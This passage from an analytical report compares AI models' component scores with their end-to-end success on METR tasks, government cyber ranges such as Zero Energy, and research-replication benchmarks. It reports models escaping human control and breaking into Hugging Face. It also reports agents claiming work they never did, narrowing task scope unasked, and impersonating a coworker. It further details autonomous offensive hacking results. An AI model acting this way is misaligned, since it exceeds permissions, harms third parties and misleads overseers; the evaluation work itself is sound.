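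The bottom rows matter more for dangerous capabilities, because someone who can make many attempts may need only one success. A 48-hour task that looks nearly impossible under a constant rate has a one-in-five chance of success under the Weibull. However, more attempts help only if the agent sometimes succeeds at that particular task.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a k below 1, so this value doesn't establish Hamilton's interpretation that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Zhao proved that a mixture can have this effect for METR's curve, and Ord had noted it in a footnote to the original paper. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that such a mixture is at least part of the explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The lower k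 for people may have a similar cause, because the human data combine people of different abilities.

If failure rates really fall during a run, an agent that has worked well for ten hours deserves more trust in the eleventh, but if the tasks just vary in difficulty, those ten hours mostly show that this task was one of the easier ones. In the running-sum experiment, the models became less accurate as they went on, which is evidence against Hamilton's reading. This evidence is cleaner because every step is equally hard, but the task is much narrower.

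### Where long tasks still fail

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

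These failures probably have little to do with length. Designing an evaluation takes a while, but current models can do most of the steps, such as writing questions and code. The models seem to lack a sense of which evaluation is worth having. METR's older tasks mostly didn't test this, because they were all scored automatically. METR had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

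Companies' own data suggest that the difference is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with horizons that OpenAI and Google have published for real work inside the companies. Naam extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

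Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from an index that combines many benchmarks, not from a direct METR measurement. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection he lists himself. Even so, METR's own horizons might be off by a factor of about two, which is much less than 33, so the kind of task probably accounts for much of the difference.

Long tasks also fail because of mistakes made near the beginning. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues had an AI annotate, the error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between that error and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. These figures are weak evidence that the failure rate falls with time, because a run can continue long after the error, which makes the error look early. The agents in these runs were also older systems.

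Wang and colleagues describe a case in a simulated company where an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. Instead, the agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting longer, or being more accurate on each later turn, would not have helped.

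### Length and variety

That run took many turns, but only two actions, the new name and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues argue that no single count of steps defines a long task, partly because failed attempts can turn a twenty-operation task into an eighty-operation one. Their example is Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which an agent can process more than 20 million tokens while making only simple decisions.

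METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they repeat. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

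The running sum is harder to split up, since each total depends on the last, but every turn uses the same two skills, looking up a number and adding it. A model could keep the total correct for a million turns and still be unable to plan a trip, and Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. An agent with access to a computer could also avoid the difficulty by writing a short program for the sum. The experiment is good evidence that small differences in reliability become large differences in how long a task a model can complete. But it tests only one handoff between skills, so it is a poor guide for predicting jumps on tasks that combine many different skills.

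METR's tasks draw on a wider range of skills, but the time a human needs for a task depends on its difficulty and variety as well as its number of steps. A twelve-hour task may contain hundreds of routine steps or one step that takes an expert hours to work out. If a new model's time horizon doubles, that alone doesn't show whether the model has become more reliable at what it could already do or has acquired a skill that several long tasks needed.

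*ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) varies the parts of the chain as well as its length. Models write programs that build machines in a simulated three-dimensional world. Some tasks require one mechanism, while others require a chain of 4 to 13 stages in which each mechanism must set off the next. An AI judge scores how each stage moves and whether it correctly triggers the next one.

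The best agents wrote programs that ran nearly every time on most tasks, but a program can run even when its machine does not work. Peng and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra repair technical errors in other models' programs without changing the designs. Many more programs then ran, but the machines' scores improved only modestly, because the repairs did not fix misplaced parts or stages that failed to set off the next one.

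## Simulated cyberattacks from start to finish

Some of the best public evidence on jumps in frontier models' capabilities comes from computer security, where evaluators have tested the same models on separate hacking skills and on whole attacks. Someone who breaks into a company usually has to find a way through many connected machines, keep track of what has worked, and try something else when a step fails. In a simulated network, or cyber range, evaluators can give a model a goal and count how often it reaches it.

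### From puzzles to whole networks

The older kind of test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string of text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a suite of these narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level tasks. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

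AISI turned to cyber ranges because even the expert puzzles test specific skills in isolation. A real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines and takes people hours, days or weeks.

The puzzles were also becoming too easy to measure progress. Like METR, AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs, but it focuses on the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in its November estimate. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

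AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, but the suite was too easy to show by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI set a fairly low cap on how much text they could use. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

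### A 32-step attack

AISI's first test of this kind was "The Last Ones", a range that simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and receives no help during the attack.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

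Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The two checkpoints could therefore be equally good at this task, although the newer one also did better on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower". That range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first never did.

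AISI notes that its estimate of frontier models' capabilities can change with a later version of the same model. A developer who tests one checkpoint and releases another may therefore miss a jump in capability between the two.

The first Cooling Tower result also shows why a failure on a cyber range is hard to interpret. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office parts of the network and never reached the industrial equipment, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

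By July, completing The Last Ones was no longer rare. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the range once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest model in cybersecurity whose weights anyone could download, had reached step 11. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts.

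The averages can be used to check the product rule against real attempts. The last column below gives each model's calculated chance of finishing all 32 steps, assuming it has the same accuracy at every step and that this accuracy would produce its average number of steps.

| Model | Average steps | Attempts completed | Completion rate if every step were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
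| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Best US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

The step accuracies behind these figures are about 95%, 96%, 98% and 99%, so a few percentage points per step separate a model that never finished from models that usually did. Every model also finished less often than the calculation predicts. There were too few attempts for any single row to prove much, but this pattern would be expected if a few steps were much harder than the rest and stopped many attempts at the same place. For example, a model that always got stuck at step 16 would also average 16 steps but never finish.

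### What the puzzles did and didn't predict

Isolated scores ranked GPT-5.5 and the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview about right. Digital Today, reporting AISI's tests, gives GPT-5.5 71.4% on the hardest puzzles and Mythos Preview 68.6%, slightly below the 73% AISI first published for Mythos Preview. The two models also did about equally well on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts in Digital Today's report and in 3 of 10 in AISI's later report.

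Puzzle results were less useful for predicting how often a model would finish. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest puzzles, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours. If it succeeded on only 80% of 12-hour tasks, and its failure rate per hour of human time were constant, it would complete a 20-hour task 69% of the time. It would then have only about a 1% chance of three or fewer successes in ten attempts. This test is imprecise because the 20 hours and many of the puzzle times are estimates. Still, a chain of steps across a network seems to have been harder for GPT-5.5 than a puzzle of similar length.

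Kimi K3's results show the reverse problem, in which a model scores zero on a component skill and still completes the whole attack. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks that test how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 reached the final stage on none of them, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 still finished The Last Ones once, which a prediction that treated this skill as essential would have ruled out. AISI planted weaknesses in the range for models to find, and presumably at least one route through them doesn't need the skill ExploitBench measures.

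These results apply to weakly defended networks. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and it does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. From the April tests, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them.

### Isolated skills and whole scenarios on the same two models

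Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, made a more direct comparison by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both isolated challenges and long scenarios.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft, explains how the company designed the scenarios. Its staff study real incidents, work out what decisions the attackers faced, and draw an attack tree, which is a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions each step requires. They then build a new network around it, so that a model can't rely on memory of a published puzzle. Some scenarios include defensive monitoring that reacts to what the model does, or simulated employees who vary in how careful they are. Irregular keeps the scenarios private.

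The design has three nested levels. A task-level test checks a single skill, such as writing code, and doesn't require the model to put steps in order or adapt. A path-level test follows one branch of the attack tree. The model has to plan and make decisions over a long sequence, but the test covers only part of an operation. A campaign-level test simulates a full attack with several possible routes and incomplete information. Only this level measures end-to-end success, and it is the hardest to design.

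Because the levels are nested, a tester can in principle see where a model fails. A model that passes the tasks but fails the paths has trouble combining steps. One that passes the paths but fails the campaign may be choosing the wrong route or unable to switch when a route is blocked. Irregular also records specific failures, such as losing track of earlier information or planning into a dead end, but says its measurement of how errors build up is still coarse.

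As Irregular argues, task-level tests hide failures of integration. This makes the model being tested look more dangerous than it is. Irregular concludes that the tests "therefore underestimate operational risk," but the underestimate comes later, when a new model stops failing at integration and task-level scores don't reflect the change.

The results for the two models come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The isolated challenges, 22 in all, fall into three areas.

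| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% | +6 |
| Isolated: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% | +15 |
| Isolated: evasion | 51% | 52% | +1 |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% | +32 |

This comes close to meeting the definition of a jump, because success on whole scenarios more than doubled while the isolated scores rose by 1, 6 and 15 points. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

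Under the product rule, small improvements in step accuracy can produce a gain of this size without any special skill at combining steps. If a scenario consisted of 20 independent steps, raising step accuracy from 93.7% to 97.4% would raise end-to-end success from 27% to 59%.

But ten scenarios are a small sample. If three went from never solved to always solved, that alone would raise the average by 30 points, almost the whole increase. Irregular doesn't publish scores for each scenario, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra improved generally or acquired a few skills it had been missing.

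### How much of the contrast is a ceiling effect?

A model that scores 94% can gain at most 6 points. GPT-6 Astra gained all the available points in two of the three isolated areas, so comparing point gains exaggerates the contrast with the scenarios, where 73 points were available.

Odds, the number of successes for each failure, allow a fairer comparison. A success rate of 80% is odds of 4, and 90% is odds of 9. UK AISI and CAISI use a similar scale to combine results from several cyber benchmarks. On Irregular's scenarios, the odds rose from 0.37 to 1.44, a factor of 3.9. If the odds on the isolated tests had risen by the same factor, network attack simulation would have gone from 94% to about 98%, and vulnerability research from 85% to about 96%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. So in these two areas, the odds on the isolated tests improved at least as much as those on the scenarios.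 The gains in percentage points were small because the scores were already near the maximum.

Isolated tests with more room for improvement tend to support this. On ExploitBench, the strongest models in July reached the final stage in about half of the tasks, and OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards. In Irregular's third suite, FrontierCyber, models attack real, current products that contain no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). The odds of success rose by a factor of 3.5, close to the factor for the scenarios. FrontierCyber isn't a pure test of single skills, since finding and exploiting an unknown flaw can take a long series of steps. But a tester who had used it instead of the easier isolated challenges would have seen a large improvement.

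FrontierCyber shows how hard it is to predict the difficulty of tasks. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard ones (17%) than on the Easy ones (14%). GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard challenges. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, which were predicted to be the hardest.

The ceiling explanation doesn't fit evasion. The score there started at 51%, and the same factor of 3.9 would have raised it to 80%, but it rose by only one point. A different kind of ceiling may still have limited the score, if some evasion challenges were too hard for the model to solve. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 isolated challenges at least once and had perfect scores in the other two areas, so the two it never solved must have been in evasion. If that area contained only five challenges, for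 example, two impossible ones would have limited the score to 60%.

The evasion score stayed flat, so better evasion didn't drive the gain on the scenarios. Most scenarios also can't require evasion as difficult as the challenges tested, since GPT-6 Astra completed scenarios more often (59%) than it passed the evasion challenges (52%). A tester who expected evasion to hold the new model back would have been wrong.

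GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in two of the three areas but still failed 41% of its attempts at scenarios, a gap that is harder to attribute to the ceiling. The steps inside a scenario may be harder than the isolated challenges, evasion may cause many of the failures, or the model may still have trouble planning and recovering from mistakes. Path-level scores would help decide between these explanations, but the assessment gives only one average for the scenarios.

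Most of the contrast in points probably comes from isolated tests that had become too easy, which a developer could partly fix by using harder ones. But the reason the scores stopped rising matters little to someone trying to predict how the next model will perform. After GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the three isolated scores had only 6 and 15 points left to gain, and no result on those two tests could have shown whether scenario success would rise to 35% or to 95%.

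### Zero Energy

The same two models were further apart on Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI made public on 1 December 2026. By then, The Last Ones was too easy for the best models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design.

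Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI's staff did not deliberately leave a route for attackers. They gave the models only an objective, so the models had to find their own way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the range, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth attempt early. GPT-6.2 Astra, the next model in the series, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, but luck could not plausibly explain the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol.

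The newest model was also faster and cheaper. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines mostly quoted GPT-6.2 Astra's best attempt, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models succeeded every time, so their results on this range now differ only in time and cost.

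AISI reports that both Astra models did original security research during their attempts, which it had not seen in any earlier range. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI did not test this research ability separately, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed because it lacked this skill. Gradual gains across many steps could also explain why success went from never to always. AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

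AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said on the day of the announcement that AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). His staff had private results on both puzzles and ranges, and had already raised their forecasts several times that year. If they were surprised, outsiders with only published benchmark scores had little chance of predicting the result.

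### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that make OpenAI's public products refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore describe what the models can do, and someone using the public version would not get the same help. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

The network ran automated security software but had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond to it. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage in a live network. The attack typically takes 15 hours, so a defender could make a big difference to the outcome.

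A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. In its next version, AISI plans to test the stages before and after gaining a foothold separately, with one starting point outside the network and another inside. The mistake makes the success rates less impressive, but it probably matters less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed.

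Several other conditions made the network easier to attack than a well-run real one. AISI turned off one group of the operating system's built-in protections because they worked badly inside the simulation. The machines had only the security updates available before September 2026. A model also needed to prove control over only one part of the network to succeed.

The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, neglected systems that most companies have. This could have made the task easier, because there was less to explore, or harder, because there were fewer ways in. Unlike a real attacker, the models had no internet access.

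AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve them. That is reasonable for this network, but the models might do worse against a real company, where defenders would be watching and the models wouldn't have the head start.

The result fills a gap in the evidence for OpenAI's September decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical. OpenAI had not reported a test in which the model, given only a general goal, carried out a whole attack on a hardened target. AISI considers that Zero Energy now provides such a test for both Astra models.

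Irregular concluded more cautiously that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." The two findings are compatible if "hardened" means something different in each. Irregular assessed attacks on real products, and neither model solved any of its Elite challenges. In one case study, GPT-6 Astra broke into part of a browser, but Irregular had switched off another layer of protection that an ordinary user would have. AISI assessed attacks on a network that followed good security practice but had no one monitoring it. Whether GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's condition depends partly on which of these counts as a hardened target.

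### Intrusions outside the simulations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company without anyone telling them to. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), a system trained to look for security weaknesses escaped human control and carried out the attack. The company was apparently Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI wrote in its August statement on Astra that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face."

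There were other such cases. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases they got in by basic means. A model doesn't need Zero Energy levels of research to get into a poorly protected real system.

Criminals and other attackers also use AI agents. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. Many of the attackers use scaffolds written for security professionals who test clients' defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) links one of these scaffolds to a reported intrusion at the European Commission.

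The July incident shows that AI models can complete intrusions outside simulations in which a tester has arranged the network for them. One case report is enough to establish that this is possible, just as one success in ten attempts was enough to show that Kimi K3 could complete The Last Ones.

Case reports can't provide a success rate, such as the 3 out of 10 a range might give, because they include only the successful attacks that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Outsiders also usually can't tell how much a human did. An attacker who picks the target, sets up the scaffold and steps in whenever the agent gets stuck may leave much the same traces as one who types a single instruction. In the July incident, the developer itself reported that its models had acted alone, which makes their independence more credible than in a criminal attack that investigators have to reconstruct.

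The lack of a disaster is also weak evidence. According to Epoch AI, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks, yet its release led to no catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts about Mythos Preview. However, the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and attackers need time to adopt new tools. In late September, Martin reported that nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of security updates. Two months later, the NCSC described a marked rise that had begun in September.

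The NCSC adds that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new abilities. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper, more numerous and more persistent. The cases so far therefore resemble The Last Ones, where a model strings known methods together against a weakly defended network, much more than Zero Energy. In its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC still treated the Zero Energy result as a warning to every organisation.

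## Research projects and software work carried through to a result

Research has no clear sign of success like that of a simulated attack, which ends when the model controls the network. A researcher has to choose a question, design a study that could answer it, write the code, run it, analyse the results and report them honestly. Each step uses the results of the one before. Code that measures the wrong quantity may run without an error and produce a convincing graph, and the mistake carries over into the analysis and the report.

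Evaluators grade most research projects against a list of requirements. Partial credit is the average share of requirements that an agent meets, and end-to-end success is the share of projects in which it meets all of them. Partial credit differs from a component score because the agent earns it within a project rather than on a separate short task. But both figures describe the same work, so comparing them shows how often an agent finishes a project that it has nearly completed.

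### How much of the project the agent does

Most benchmarks score one stage of research, one experiment or only the final product, according to *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026). *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers the whole process. An agent receives a query and an empty workspace, then plans, reads the literature, runs experiments, analyses them, writes a report and checks it.

*PaperBench* (2025) asks agents to replicate published AI papers from scratch, so the research question and study design are already set. It grades each attempt with a tree of requirements that the papers' authors helped check. The tree starts with the whole paper and divides it into smaller parts until each one is a yes-or-no question. An AI judge answers these questions, and the answers are weighted and combined into a score for the paper. Suppose one experiment has a weight of 2 for correct code, 1 for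 running it and 1 for matching the published result. An agent that writes correct code but never runs it gets half the credit for that experiment.

A cheaper variant, Code-Dev, checks the code without running it, as *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains. Qwen, a Chinese developer, reports that its model Qwen3.8-Max scores 93.0% on this variant, which does not test whether the code would reproduce any results.

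RE-Bench, a 2024 test of research engineering, gives an agent a machine-learning task and scores the agent on how far it improves a specified numerical measure. The agent can choose its own method, but the goal is fixed. Because there is always room for a better number, RE-Bench can compare how far agents got, but it has no natural point at which a project counts as complete.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) combines 11 benchmarks, two of which, E2E-Bench and E2E-Bench-Hard, cover whole projects in AI and language processing. Each has 40 test projects. The agent receives an idea and a description of how to test it, and must submit a report, the code and the files its experiments produced. The hard projects typically have 10 to 15 required steps. Most of the other benchmarks in AstaBench test skills such as finding papers, so the overall score does not measure performance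 on whole projects.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) leave more decisions to the agent in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a successful follow-up would have to establish. In about half of the 15 projects, the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question, but a human expert has already chosen a question worth asking.

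*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller unit of work. It consists of 75 individual requests from researchers' real projects, such as repairing a script after a failed run. Each task keeps the workspace as it was at the time of the request, including outdated drafts and abandoned attempts, and comes with a summary of the earlier decisions that still applied.

### Most of the steps, few of the projects

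In Bragg and colleagues' 2025 results, the best agent on the hard projects was Asta Panda, running Claude Sonnet 4, which is now an old model. It completed 68% of the steps on average but finished only one project in 40 (3%). The highest completion rate on either set was 5%, or two projects. A project with 12 of its 13 steps done counts as 92% in the average but as unfinished in the completion rate. Bragg and colleagues explain the difference with the product rule, by which an agent with a 70% chance of completing each of ten steps has about a 3% chance of completing them all.

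A newer system has done better on the same hard projects. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, report that their own research system, running a DeepSeek model, met 82% of the 507 requirements and finished 4 of the 40 projects.

Another eight projects scored at least 90% but were incomplete. No project had more than 17 requirements, so each of these eight must have missed exactly one. A successor that met those eight missed requirements and improved nowhere else would raise partial credit from 82% to 84%, but would triple the number of finished projects from 4 to 12.

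No single missing skill accounts for the eight. In the six that Li, Yang and colleagues describe in detail, a different item was missing each time, such as repeated runs, an additional dataset or a measure of computing efficiency. Across all 40 projects, the most common gap was in repeated runs and statistical tests, which affected 16 projects. Some failures had little to do with ability. In one project on medication records, the agent missed six of the 13 requirements because it could not access two old models that the task named.

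The ARE-bench results are also useful for testing the product rule. The figures in the last column below are calculated as if every project had the average number of requirements (12.7 for AstaBench and 15.6 for ARE-bench) and failures were independent.

| Test and agent | Requirements met | Everything met | Product-rule estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E-Bench-Hard, Asta Panda | 68% | 3% | 1% |
| E2E-Bench-Hard, Qiushi Engine | 82% | 10% | 8% |
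| ARE-bench, Kimi K3 | 85% | 28% | 8% |
| ARE-bench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89% | 40% | 17% |
| ARE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 57% | 20% |
| ARE-bench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 66% | 31% |

The estimate is about right for Qiushi Engine but far too low for every agent on ARE-bench, so failures there must cluster in particular tasks. Qiushi Engine and Kimi K3 have the same estimate, but Kimi K3 completed nearly three times the share of its tasks. A partial score is therefore a poor guide to completion unless the tester also knows how the failures are spread across tasks.

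Models with similar partial credit can also differ greatly in how many tasks they complete. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol are less than four points apart on requirements and almost 27 points apart on finished tasks. This gap shows how easily a jump in completion could occur, though it isn't one itself, because the models come from different companies.

### Requirements that nobody repeats

Lin and colleagues also found that a narrow checklist can hide such a difference. When they counted only whether an agent had delivered what the request asked for and followed general professional norms, Kimi K3 passed 69.8% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 69.3%. They then rescored the same work with added requirements from earlier decisions or workspace files, and the pass rates fell to 28.4% for Kimi K3 and 40.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

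In one of these tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to repair a program so that training would run again. It delivered a component with the right name but replaced the method with a simpler one that left out the essential calculation. A test that checked only whether the program ran would have passed it. This failure resembles that of the trip planners that lost earlier requirements as a conversation went on, except that here the requirement may be in a paper or configuration file not mentioned in the current request.

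Checking whether the result is right is a weak point in full replications too. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 93 papers from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, and the specialist software each experiment needs. They reran every submission from a clean start and gave credit only for results that reappeared. GPT-6 Astra had the highest partial credit, 59%, but scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 papers (14%). Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 93.0% on Code-Dev, earned 47% partial credit and fully reproduced 5% of the papers. The two benchmarks cover different fields, so not all of that drop comes from having to run the code.

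Wu and colleagues scored each attempt separately for building the model, running it and validating the result. GPT-6 Astra averaged 73% for building, 69% for running and 53% for validation. Across ten agents, 304 attempts earned at least 80% for both building and running, but only 53 of them (17%) counted as full reproductions. Most of the other 251 would presumably have fallen short even with perfect scores for building and running. An agent that learned to validate its results could turn many of these attempts into full reproductions at once, so the rate of full reproductions could plausibly jump.

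The scores also depend on the grader. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the less mechanical requirements in PAPERBENCHX, including those for its own work. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports that people who checked 50 of the AI judge's scores for AstaBench agreed with 92% of them. But grading errors compound, just as agents' errors do. If a judge wrongly failed 8% of the requirements that an agent had met, independently of one another, a perfect project with 12.7 requirements would pass only about 35% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, since some of the judge's errors probably favour the agent.

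### Reports of work that never happened

Bragg and colleagues included a control agent called Faker, which invents a report, code and results without doing any research. It earned 39% partial credit on the ordinary projects and 25% on the hard ones, but it completed none. A low partial score can therefore come mostly from plausible writing. According to the survey of research benchmarks, in 16% of AstaBench's checks the report appeared to satisfy a requirement, but the code or files contradicted this.

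Lee and colleagues counted a paper as successful only if it also passed an integrity check. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers, with no time limit and the scientists' conditions stated in full. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. A paper fails the check if it fails a single item, and the check also counts mismatches between the paper and the code, which may be honest mistakes.

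GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead may partly reflect bias towards its own papers. Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't appear in the completion rate, because neither model finished a paper. A tester would expect a long run of zeros before a jump, but would also see one if the remaining conditions were well out of reach.

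Lee and colleagues read the agents' records and found that the agents checked their own work leniently, seldom reversed bad decisions, and reduced the scope of the project without being told to. A larger budget would not obviously fix any of these problems.

### The newest scores on long projects

GPT-6 Astra completed the Zero Energy cyber range every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The improvement was much smaller on long tasks at a computer terminal. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which has 77 tasks and counts a task as resolved at 95% credit, GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 42% and GPT-6 Astra 48%. But on a subset of 47 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 14 and GPT-6 Astra 13. In PAPERBENCHX, the number of papers fully reproduced rose only from 9 to 13.

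A tester who had seen only these results would have had no reason to expect the result on Zero Energy. Whatever GPT-6 Astra gained mattered far more for one kind of long task than for others. So neither a jump in one field nor the lack of one is good evidence of whether there has been a jump in another.

*OWE-Bench* (November 2026) sets long tasks in software, physical engineering, scientific computing and machine learning. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 29.1% and its successor, Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 44.2%. The 95% ranges for the two Fable models are far apart. Fable 5.2 may have scored higher partly because it worked for longer, using 86% of the available time on average, compared with 65% for Fable 5.1. These are average scores, so they don't show how many tasks Fable 5.2 got entirely right.

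### Calculations with one right answer

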